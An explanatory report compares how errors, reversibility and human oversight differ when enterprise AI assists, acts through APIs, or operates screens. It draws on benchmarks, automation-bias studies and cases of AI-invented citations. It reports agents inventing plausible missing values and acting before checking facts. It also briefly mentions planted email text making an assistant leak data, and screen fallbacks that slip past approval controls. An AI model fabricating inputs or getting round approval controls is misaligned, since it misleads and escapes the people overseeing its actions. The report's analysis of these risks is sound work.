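# Assistant, agentic and computer-use AI in enterprise work: how errors, reversibility and oversight differ

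## What are the three modes, and who carries out the action in each?

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence for much ordinary office work, such as answering customers, reconciling accounts, updating records and paying bills. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and now images) and produces text in reply. A language model can't change a company's records on its own. The effect of its output depends on the software around it and the people who use it, which are arranged in three main ways.

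In *assistant mode*, the AI produces text, an analysis or a proposed action, and a person decides what to do and does it. In *agentic mode*, the AI plans and carries out a multi-step task itself by sending requests directly to other programs. In *computer-use mode*, the AI operates software roughly as an employee would, reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Vendors often use "agent" for both of the last two, but this report separates them because requests and clicks go wrong in different ways, and a supervisor has different things to look at in each case.

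An action's mode depends on whether a person or the AI performs it, through what interface, and where, if anywhere, a person can see it before it takes effect. An action's *commit point* is the moment it takes effect in a live system or reaches another person. Before then, a mistake affects only a draft. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, uses a scale similar to the question of who performs the action. Its scale of delegated authority runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of a system. The review treats the interface separately, which is sensible because a firm can give an AI a lot of authority through either kind of interface.

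### Tool calls, APIs and screens

In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model operates under; tools, such as email or expense software; and an environment, which determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

Anthropic's example is a claim for travel expenses. The AI transcribes photos of receipts, extracts the amounts and vendors, assigns categories and submits the claim, which it couldn't do without tools. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap and the AI doesn't have the figure, it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. Anthropic uses "agent" for an AI that works in this loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting, as opposed to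 a chatbot that answers questions.

A model uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a short structured message that names an operation and gives its inputs, such as looking up supplier 4471 or sending specified text to a specified address. The harness receives the message, applies whatever rules it has, runs the operation and returns the result to the model.

An agent's request often goes to an *API* (application programming interface), a set of named operations that one program offers to others, with stated inputs for each. Zhu and Cai consider APIs the most legible way for an agent to act. The receiving service can check who is calling, reject a request that lacks a required input, record the request and send back a structured answer. A request can pass these checks and still be wrong, for example if an account number has the right number of digits but belongs to the wrong company.

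The graphical interface is the version of the software that people see, with its buttons, menus and text fields. An AI that works through it receives a screenshot (or sometimes a text outline of the screen) and replies with an instruction to click somewhere or type something. These instructions can also be tool calls. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes an arrangement in which the model requests screenshots and desktop actions through tool calls, and the developer's own application runs them. Agentic mode and computer-use mode can therefore both involve tool calls, and the difference is whether the call names a business operation, such as "change bank details", or a spot on a screen. By this definition, clicking through web pages in a browser counts as computer use, although some vendors list browser work as a separate feature.

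### An invoice and a change of bank details

In an invented example, a firm buys packaging from a supplier and has an invoice for £18,400 due on Friday. On Tuesday, an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details for all future payments. To pay the invoice as the email asks, someone has to take two consequential actions: change the account number on the supplier's record and release the payment. The email may be genuine or it may come from a fraudster, and nobody can tell which from its wording. To find out, someone would have to ring the supplier on a number the firm already had.

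The first of those two actions, the change to the record, looks like this in each mode:

| Mode | Who changes the record | Interface | What a person can check beforehand | Commit point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The clerk | The finance system's screens | The AI's draft, then the form while filling it in | The clerk saves the change |
| Agentic | The AI | The finance system's API | The tool call, if the harness holds it for approval | The finance system executes the call |
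| Computer-use | The AI | The supplier portal's web pages | The completed form, if someone is watching or the AI stops to ask | The portal processes the AI's click on "Save" |

In assistant mode the clerk gives the AI the email and asks for help. The AI extracts the new account number, drafts a change request and perhaps adds a note that the details differ from those on file. Then nothing happens until the clerk opens the finance system and enters the number. The clerk may do this carelessly, of course, but the change has to pass through a person's hands. (If the AI looked up the existing record to make the comparison, it made a tool call to do so. That was only a lookup. The change is still the clerk's.)

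In agentic mode, the clerk hands over the whole job, or a rule does so automatically whenever such an email comes in. The AI reads the email, finds the supplier, and sends one call to update the account number and another to schedule the payment. A person sees the update in advance only if someone has configured the harness to stop there. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each kind of action: always allow, needs approval, or block. A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The same arrangement in the finance system would allow lookups and hold every change of bank details for approval. The held call is short and exact, which helps the reviewer, but it may contain only the new account number. The reviewer needs the old number for comparison, and would then see it only if someone had designed the approval screen to show it.

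A clerk who presses "Approve" on that screen is working in agentic mode with *step approval*, in which a person must accept each proposed action before it runs. This may feel like assistant mode to the clerk, but the AI has prepared the exact request that will run, and the clerk only accepts or rejects it.

For computer-use mode, suppose the firm keeps supplier details in a web portal that has no API. The AI opens the portal, searches for the supplier, opens the record, clicks "Edit", clears the old account number, types the new one and clicks "Save". Nearly all of these steps are harmless, unless the portal saves entries as they are typed. The click on "Save" commits the change, but its instruction gives only a position on the screen, like the instruction for any other click, so a reviewer has to see the form to know what it will do.

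OpenAI designed its Operator model to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. In an example from the *Operator System Card* (2025), the model has selected a batch of emails for deletion and stops to ask whether it should proceed. The user can therefore step in just before an action takes effect, provided that the model recognises that the action needs confirmation. OpenAI's examples of possible mistakes range in severity from a typo in a sent email to the transfer of a large sum to the wrong party.

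That second kind of mistake is the main concern here, and it has its own commit point. Saving a wrong account number damages a record, but the money goes to the wrong account only when the payment runs. That may be three days later, or a few seconds later if the AI has the authority both to change the record and to run the payment.

### Why firms use the screen at all

Firms usually have an AI work through the screen because there is no API to call, even though an API would give them an exact request to check and record. Older systems, suppliers' websites and software that a company wrote for itself can often be used only through the screen. When GitHub, the software-development platform, added computer use to its Copilot assistant, GitHub (2026) named "legacy and GUI-only software" among the targets (GUI stands for graphical user interface). The trade-press article *Microsoft Copilot Studio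 Brings Computer-Using Agents to the Enterprise* goes further and asserts that legacy applications, vendor portals and specialised business platforms "rarely offer APIs", so employees end up entering the data by hand. That fits common experience of office software, but neither source measures how much of it lacks an API.

A deployment at Graebel, which manages employee relocations, is close to the supplier example. The company receives thousands of requests a year, most as unstructured emails with attachments and special instructions. Its platform, Global Connect, had no API support, and earlier attempts at automation were too rigid for the variety of requests. According to Microsoft's *New and improved computer-using agents, a new workflows experience*, Graebel's agent now reads the incoming emails, checks the requests against business rules, operates Global Connect through its screens and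 passes on exceptions when needed. The case shows that a firm has put this pattern into live use. Microsoft, which sells the tool, reports less manual work and faster turnaround but gives no figures for either.

Cost is another reason, because even where an API exists, somebody has to connect the AI to it, test the connection and maintain it. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 pitch to businesses, emphasizes that the model can work in the applications staff already use, without extensive preparation or engineering. Firms previously automated screen work with scripts that repeated fixed sequences of clicks, but Microsoft points out that such scripts tend to break when a page changes. A model that interprets the page each time has a better chance of finding a button that has moved.

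Working through a graphical interface loses the structure that an API provides. Zhu and Cai describe the choice between them as a trade between explicit meaning and coverage. An API operation has a name and precise inputs. A graphical interface gives access to almost anything a person can see, but what a click means depends on the layout, the timing, the active window and sometimes information that isn't visible.

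### From a developers' beta to office software

Computer use as a product is only about two years old. Anthropic released it to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024, and *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024), published the same day, explained that Anthropic did not host a computer for the model. Developers had to provide one, and their software sent Claude text and screenshots from it.

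OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Users described a task, and Operator carried it out in its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the model was meant to hand control back to the user for logins and payment details, ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and decline banking transactions. It could perhaps have filled in the supplier's new details, but it was meant to refuse to pay the £18,400 through a bank's website. By July 2025 OpenAI had integrated Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode".

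Computer use moved into business software mostly in 2026. Anthropic brought it to its desktop apps in March, at first as a research preview for individual subscribers (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). Microsoft made it generally available to business customers on 13 May in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents (Lazrek, 2026, *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with computer use as a headline feature. Reporting on that launch in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) credited Anthropic with pioneering computer use but judged that it was still not a mainstream part of work for most people.

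More releases followed within weeks. GitHub opened its public preview on 1 October. Google added computer use to the Mac app of its Gemini assistant in November (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*). On 20 November, Anthropic began gradually rolling out a beta to its Team and Enterprise plans (Anthropic, *Release notes*).

Business customers can usually choose whether to turn these features on. On Anthropic's business plans, computer use works only after an account owner turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. At launch, OpenAI left the GPT-6 Astra model itself off by default for enterprise customers. Administrators can limit the model to approved websites and desktop applications and require confirmation before consequential actions.

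### One task can pass through all three modes

Products used to be closer to having one mode each, but a firm that buys an assistant now can't be sure it will only assist. Until autumn 2026, Anthropic's business customers chose between a chat product and Cowork, a separate product for longer tasks that the AI carries out itself. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced the end of that choice on 23 October. A conversation now starts as a chat, and when a task requires running code or working with files, Claude continues in a cloud environment and returns the finished work. The merger spares users a decision they found confusing, but it also removes a visible sign that the AI has gone from advising to acting.

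The change from tool calls to clicks can happen inside a task as well. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude first looks for a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If it has none for the job, it may try a browser, and after that it works directly on the screen. Anthropic says Claude can pull messages through a Slack connector in seconds, while navigating Slack on the screen takes much longer and produces more errors. Microsoft supports a similar mixture by letting firms design workflows that combine API actions, approvals, business rules and work through the screen.

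Handling the supplier's email might involve all three modes. The clerk asks in a chat whether the new bank details match those on file, and the AI, in assistant mode, answers that they don't. The clerk writes, "OK, update them." The AI switches to agentic mode and changes the record through a connector to the finance system. The firm also keeps a copy of the details in the old supplier portal, which has no connector, so the AI switches to computer-use mode, opens the portal and types in the number. The clerk has written two short messages and may not have noticed either change of mode.

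The clerk would probably see some permission prompts. Anthropic's Claude must get the user's permission before using each application, and so must GitHub's Copilot, which also lets the user allow an app permanently. But permission to use the portal covers both viewing and editing a supplier's record, so a clerk who grants it may not have seen the new account number.

This is why the three modes describe actions better than products. It is often not useful to ask whether a product is an assistant or an agent, but there is always an answer to who changed an account number and through what. This distinction matters for the rules a firm writes. Zhu and Cai recommend that mixed systems use structured calls where these are adequate, fall back on the screen when necessary, and apply the same policy to both. Otherwise, they warn, the fallback becomes a way around the controls. A firm creates this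 gap if it holds every API change of bank details for approval but lets the AI edit the same details through the portal without approval.

Administrators can close part of it by switching interfaces off. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists separate controls for the built-in browser, browser work through a Chrome extension, and computer use on the desktop. But turning off desktop control stops the AI from looking up a supplier's record in a desktop application as well as from altering it there. To allow lookups but block changes, a firm needs a rule about the action itself.

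## What goes wrong when the AI only suggests and a person acts?

In assistant mode, the AI can only make mistakes in the text it writes. It may state something false, cite a source that doesn't exist, leave out a fact the reader needed, or give bad advice. With the supplier's email, it might misread a digit of the new account number. It might tell the clerk that the email looks genuine, which it has no way of knowing. Or it might draft a change request without mentioning that the details differ from those on file. The omission is probably the hardest to notice, because the draft contains nothing false to check.

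A clerk still has to act on the assistant's draft, so the harm the assistant does depends on how often it is wrong and how often the clerk fails to notice.

### How often leading models guess

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures hallucination with a test called AA-Omniscience. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The model gets no documents or search tool, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to a question about the energy content of coal coke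 is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

The hallucination rate leaves out everything the model got right:

*Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)*

A rate of 50% means that in half the cases where the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers were wrong.

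The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late October, the rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, the rates were 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had risen to second place in the firm's overall ranking, so a more capable model can also guess more often.

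Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and about 2 wrong. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the current version still uses that formula, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 means about 65 right and 17 wrong. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Opus on these questions, but someone who checks none would be much safer with Carbon.

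An office assistant usually can search or already has the relevant documents, so these figures don't predict its error rate at work. Searching doesn't eliminate hallucinations, though. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The products have changed since, but in spring 2026 courts were still finding cases invented by tools of this kind.

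### How many errors get past the reviewer

A simple model puts the two parts together:

*Errors that get through = the AI's error rate × the share of errors the reviewer misses*

Suppose a finance team uses an assistant to draft 1,000 supplier records a month, and a clerk checks each draft before entering it. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Older model | Better model, same checking | Better model, weaker checking |
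|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Share the clerk misses | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 8 | 24 |

The better model makes 2.5 times fewer errors, but the firm still ends up worse off if the clerk misses more than 50% of them, which is 2.5 times the share missed before.

That could happen because the clerk finds mistakes less often. With the older model, the clerk finds one in about every 12 drafts, which is often enough to keep looking. With the better model, even a careful clerk finds one in about every 31, and after a few weeks without any, checking starts to feel like a waste of time. Higher volume can have the same effect. If the firm likes the new model enough to put 3,000 records a month through it, 24 errors get through even if the clerk checks as carefully as before.

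The formula counts a misspelt street name the same as a wrong account number. It also ignores the mistakes the clerk would have made without AI, and the times when a reviewer replaces a correct suggestion with a wrong one. The jump from 20% to 60% is an assumption, so it needs to be compared with what experiments have found about how people check.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, takes this distinction from older research on human operators.

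*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
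|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI made a wrong suggestion. But the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the readers' error rate shouldn't be applied to a real clinic.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support increased their chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably an odds ratio, since most success rates are too high to increase tenfold). Incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

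Trials with language models have become more favourable over time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. It also reports that in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or second opinion.

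Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of these trials. Presumably they sometimes rejected good advice, which is also a failure of review. A reviewer who rejected every suggestion would let no AI errors through, but the assistant would then be useless.

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation didn't remove the effect.

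Outside medicine, the most relevant result for office work comes from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. The extra effort was only that of a labelling task.

Automation bias may, however, be weaker when experts do tasks that suit their expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a task from their real work found much weaker bias. The four that found none all used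 experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, is also partly reassuring. It compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling them apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So the doctors don't seem to have copied the AI's assessments wholesale, though the comparison can't show how many wrong suggestions they would have caught.

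Together, these studies are good evidence that automation bias exists and affects professionals too, but they don't provide a number for the second half of the formula. Most of them are medical and short. A clerk who checks the same kind of draft every day for a year works under different conditions and is probably more prone to the bias.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers ought to be good at reviewing AI suggestions. They have a professional duty to the court, opposing counsel has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two.

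Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if the court itself found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398. On 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

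The list has roughly tripled in less than ten months. Some of that growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin found later. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI, so the total can't give an error rate. It also leaves out invented cases that were caught before filing or haven't been caught yet.

The fifty latest decisions on the list in early May give a fair picture of the usual consequences. In 28 of them, the person responsible had no lawyer. None of those 28 people was fined, and more than half were warned. Of the 18 lawyers, nine have a monetary penalty recorded against them, from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Alabama's Supreme Court imposed the largest, in a case with five invented precedents and three false quotations. A New York lawyer who blamed viruses and malware on his computer was fined $1,500. Courts also struck out briefs,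 ordered extra training and referred lawyers to their bar associations.

In three of the lawyers' cases, the database lists the tool as a specialist legal product from LexisNexis or CoCounsel. Those lawyers were paying for a professional tool but still needed to open the cases they cited.

Sometimes the judge also missed the invented material. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in *Payne v. The State*. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

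### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces jobseekers' welfare obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was part of a job that cost A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, later warned of errors in it, according to Newsday (2025). The department received a journalist's questions on 22 August and demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day.

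Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released list some of the problems in Deloitte's report. It cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title, and the journalist noted that Deloitte had cited it in support of a design principle when it argued the opposite. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, revealed that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

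The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Deloitte accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised to it for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The employment department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

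Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review of the documents. On the web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department describes the result as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted and the reference list rewritten. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood, and they may well have, but a client pays a firm like Deloitte partly so that it doesn't have to check for itself.

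### Why nobody made the easy checks

Someone could have caught any of the invented works by searching for its title in a library catalogue. One reason nobody did is that the false references looked just like the true ones. A full citation with page numbers used to be fairly good evidence that someone had seen the page, because inventing one took more effort than looking it up. A language model can produce a true or false citation in a second, so a full citation is no longer much evidence of careful work, but readers still treat it as such.

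Deloitte had also given the AI what looked like a clerical task. Formatting a reference shouldn't create new facts, but a model completing a partial one may guess the missing details. A manager who thinks of the job as formatting will not assign a lawyer to check it.

Checking 150 footnotes at two minutes each takes five hours, nearly all of it spent on references that turn out to be fine. People in the labelling experiment made fewer corrections when a correction took a little more effort, so it isn't surprising that busy professionals skip five hours of dull work. They could have lost a lot, but the penalty was uncertain and months away, while the deadline was probably close.

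The people who did notice had knowledge that the reviewers lacked or didn't use. Rudge worked in the field, and Burton Crawford knew which books she had written.

### Is assistant mode the safe one?

Assistant mode has a real advantage: the AI can't reach the commit point alone, and a person who must copy each change into the finance system can only do damage at human speed. The AI needs no power to alter records. (It can still leak data if planted text in an email manipulates it.)

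But this protection depends on how well the person checks the AI's work. If the clerk accepts whatever the AI drafts, the firm has roughly the error rate of an agent with the same model, plus a record showing that a person approved everything. The AI used by the lawyers and Deloitte had no authority to act, but its invented sources still reached courts and a government because nobody checked them first.

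It is fair to call assistant mode safer when a competent person really checks the AI's work, but a click on "Save" doesn't prove that they did. For the £18,400 invoice, even reading the AI's draft carefully isn't enough, because the draft could accurately reflect a fraudulent email. Only the phone call to the supplier would reveal the fraud.

Showing the reviewer sources next to claims probably helps most with factual errors. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the output easy to verify compared with doing the task alone. For a change to a supplier's bank details, it is therefore more useful to show the old number, the new number and the supplier's phone number on file side by side than a paragraph arguing that the new details are right. In a legal brief, each citation should link to the relevant passage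 of the judgment. A list of references written by the same AI doesn't help, because the invented works appeared in the references.

Expertise also affects how often people accept wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI outputs. This is a problem for firms that have their most junior staff check AI drafts.

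The reviewer also needs time, although the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some work in which people relied on automation more when rushed and other work in which they relied on it less. A firm still has to set aside some of the time the AI saves on drafting for verification. It can also ask reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance in experiments. The clerk, for example, would ring the supplier before reading the AI's assessment. The 2026 diagnosis trial is a reason not to insist on this order everywhere, since AI advice helped there whether it came before or after people formed their own view.

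Finally, someone has to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. Yet lawyers already answered for their filings, and many still didn't check them, so a general signature seems too weak. It is harder to falsely sign a statement that one has opened every case. Courts have begun to ask for something more specific than a general signature. A federal court in Maine ordered new firm procedures and a certification after one such filing, and UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

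A firm can test whether its reviewers are checking drafts by slipping some with known errors into the queue and counting how many come back corrected. This measures the share of errors its own staff miss, on its own documents and with its current model, which published experiments can't do.

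## What new errors appear when the AI acts through tools and APIs?

In agentic mode, the AI's mistake can be a payment, a deletion or a change to a record, not just an error in a draft. An agent can still misread a digit or invent a fact, but it can also choose the wrong operation, run the right one on the wrong account, or keep working after something has gone wrong.

### Errors at each step of the loop

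An agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, chooses a tool, fills in the tool's arguments (the inputs it needs), reads the result, and then continues, changes the plan or stops. Suppose a firm's agent is given the supplier's email about the new bank details and told to deal with it.

The agent might plan to find the supplier, update the account number and schedule the £18,400 payment, but leave out the phone call to the supplier. If the email is fraudulent, the agent can carry out every step in the plan correctly and still pay a thief.

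*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents establish the facts before they act. In the simplest cases, a model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others, the agent had to look up the facts with tools and then take one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, judged 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the cases that required it to investigate and then act. The two sets contain different cases, and an agent fails if it makes the right refund without checking first. Once agents had the evidence they needed, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Failures often began earlier, when an agent stopped investigating or acted too soon. An agent may therefore change a supplier's bank details without ringing the supplier first, even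 if it can correctly answer that someone should.

The agent may then choose the wrong tool. If it creates a new supplier instead of updating the existing one, the firm ends up with two records, one with the old account number and one with the new. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents on office workflows, describes an agent that made this substitution after an update failed. The mistake is hard to spot because the new record looks fine by itself.

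Probably the most typical error of agentic mode is a valid call with the wrong meaning, which can happen when the agent fills in the arguments. Suppose an agent has to update the bank details of supplier 4471, and a company with a similar name is number 4417. If the agent enters 4417, the call passes all the finance system's checks, and the system changes the wrong company's bank details and reports success. According to *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), models now have more trouble with the meaning of calls than with their syntax. This shift is only partly good for firms, because software rejects malformed calls automatically but has no way to recognise a call like this one as a mistake.

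Lin and colleagues give a subtler example. A customer has two charges, C1 and C2, both for $49.99. The agent looks up C1 and then refunds C2. The amount is right, but the agent never checked that C2 was a duplicate or that the customer was entitled to a refund.

Missing information can also lead to a wrong argument in a tool call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which, when the user left out a required value, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. A clerk can still use a draft with a missing value, whereas a tool call won't run without the value but will run with a guess.

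The agent then reads the result, which may be wrong. *RITE* (2026) examines silent tool errors, in which a tool returns a wrong value in the correct format with no error message. If a lookup returns a supplier's old phone number, for example, the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Sometimes the agent never receives a result. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which an agent pays an invoice but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and pays twice. With the packaging supplier, that would be £36,800. If the agent instead assumes the payment succeeded, it may leave the invoice unpaid, and if it requests a refund to be safe, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. The agent can't work out by reasoning whether the payment went through, so the payment system has to let it check, or recognise the second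 request as a repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that recognising repeats can also fail, because a model writes the request afresh each time and an identifier derived from the first request may not match the second.

Finally, the agent has to decide whether to continue. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of calls can add up to something the firm would never have approved, even if each call is acceptable on its own. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. When both bookings succeed, the agent notices that it is €100 over budget and cancels the hotel, which leaves the traveller with a non-refundable flight and nowhere to stay.

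### IBM's recruitment agent

IBM Consulting runs recruitment for other companies, and its staff spend much of their time collecting figures from different systems and reconciling spreadsheets. Since mid-2025, IBM has piloted an agent called CUGA (Computer Using Generalist Agent) for this work. Despite the name, CUGA used only APIs in the pilot, because IBM switched off its browser agent to meet governance requirements.

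*From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, by Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, describes CUGA, a system with one loop inside another. The outer loop divides a request into sub-tasks and records the steps, the values found and any changes of plan. The inner loop gives each sub-task to a specialised agent. For a question about recruitment data, this agent selects the relevant APIs and writes code that calls them and combines the results. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. If a result doesn't have the expected format, CUGA repairs the plan or the inputs before it continues.

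In one case, a user asked which recruitment channel to prioritise for a vacancy. CUGA called one API for the number of candidates and another for a summary of recommendations, matched the results by channel, and recommended LinkedIn. It also showed which calls it had made, with what inputs, and how it had combined the results. An analyst could therefore check whether CUGA had looked up the wrong vacancy.

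IBM tested the CUGA agent on 26 tasks taken from analysts' work, and it got 87% right. Of its first attempts, 79% were valid (78% in one of the paper's tables), compared with 62% for a simpler agent. That share fell by 11 points when IBM removed the step that reviews and retries failed calls. Most failures were on questions that CUGA should have declined because the available APIs couldn't answer them. The results are encouraging, but with only 26 tasks, each task changes the score by almost four percentage points. IBM also estimates from simulated workflows that an answer might take two to five minutes instead of about 20.

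The most important safeguard was probably the choice of APIs. CUGA had access to 13, all read-only, so it could not change a candidate's record or send anyone an offer. Although it ran the whole agentic loop, its worst possible mistake was a wrong answer, which could affect a candidate only if a recruiter acted on it. IBM hopes to let CUGA create and update records later. The same 87% would then be more worrying, because mistakes could change records directly. CUGA's format checks would catch a missing field, but not a correctly formatted change to the wrong candidate.

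### How errors add up over a long task

Reliable single steps don't guarantee a reliable task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is:

*P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ*

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a 69-step task succeeds just under half the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
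|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The formula is a useful warning, but it wrongly assumes that one failed step always ruins an agent's task and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at the next.

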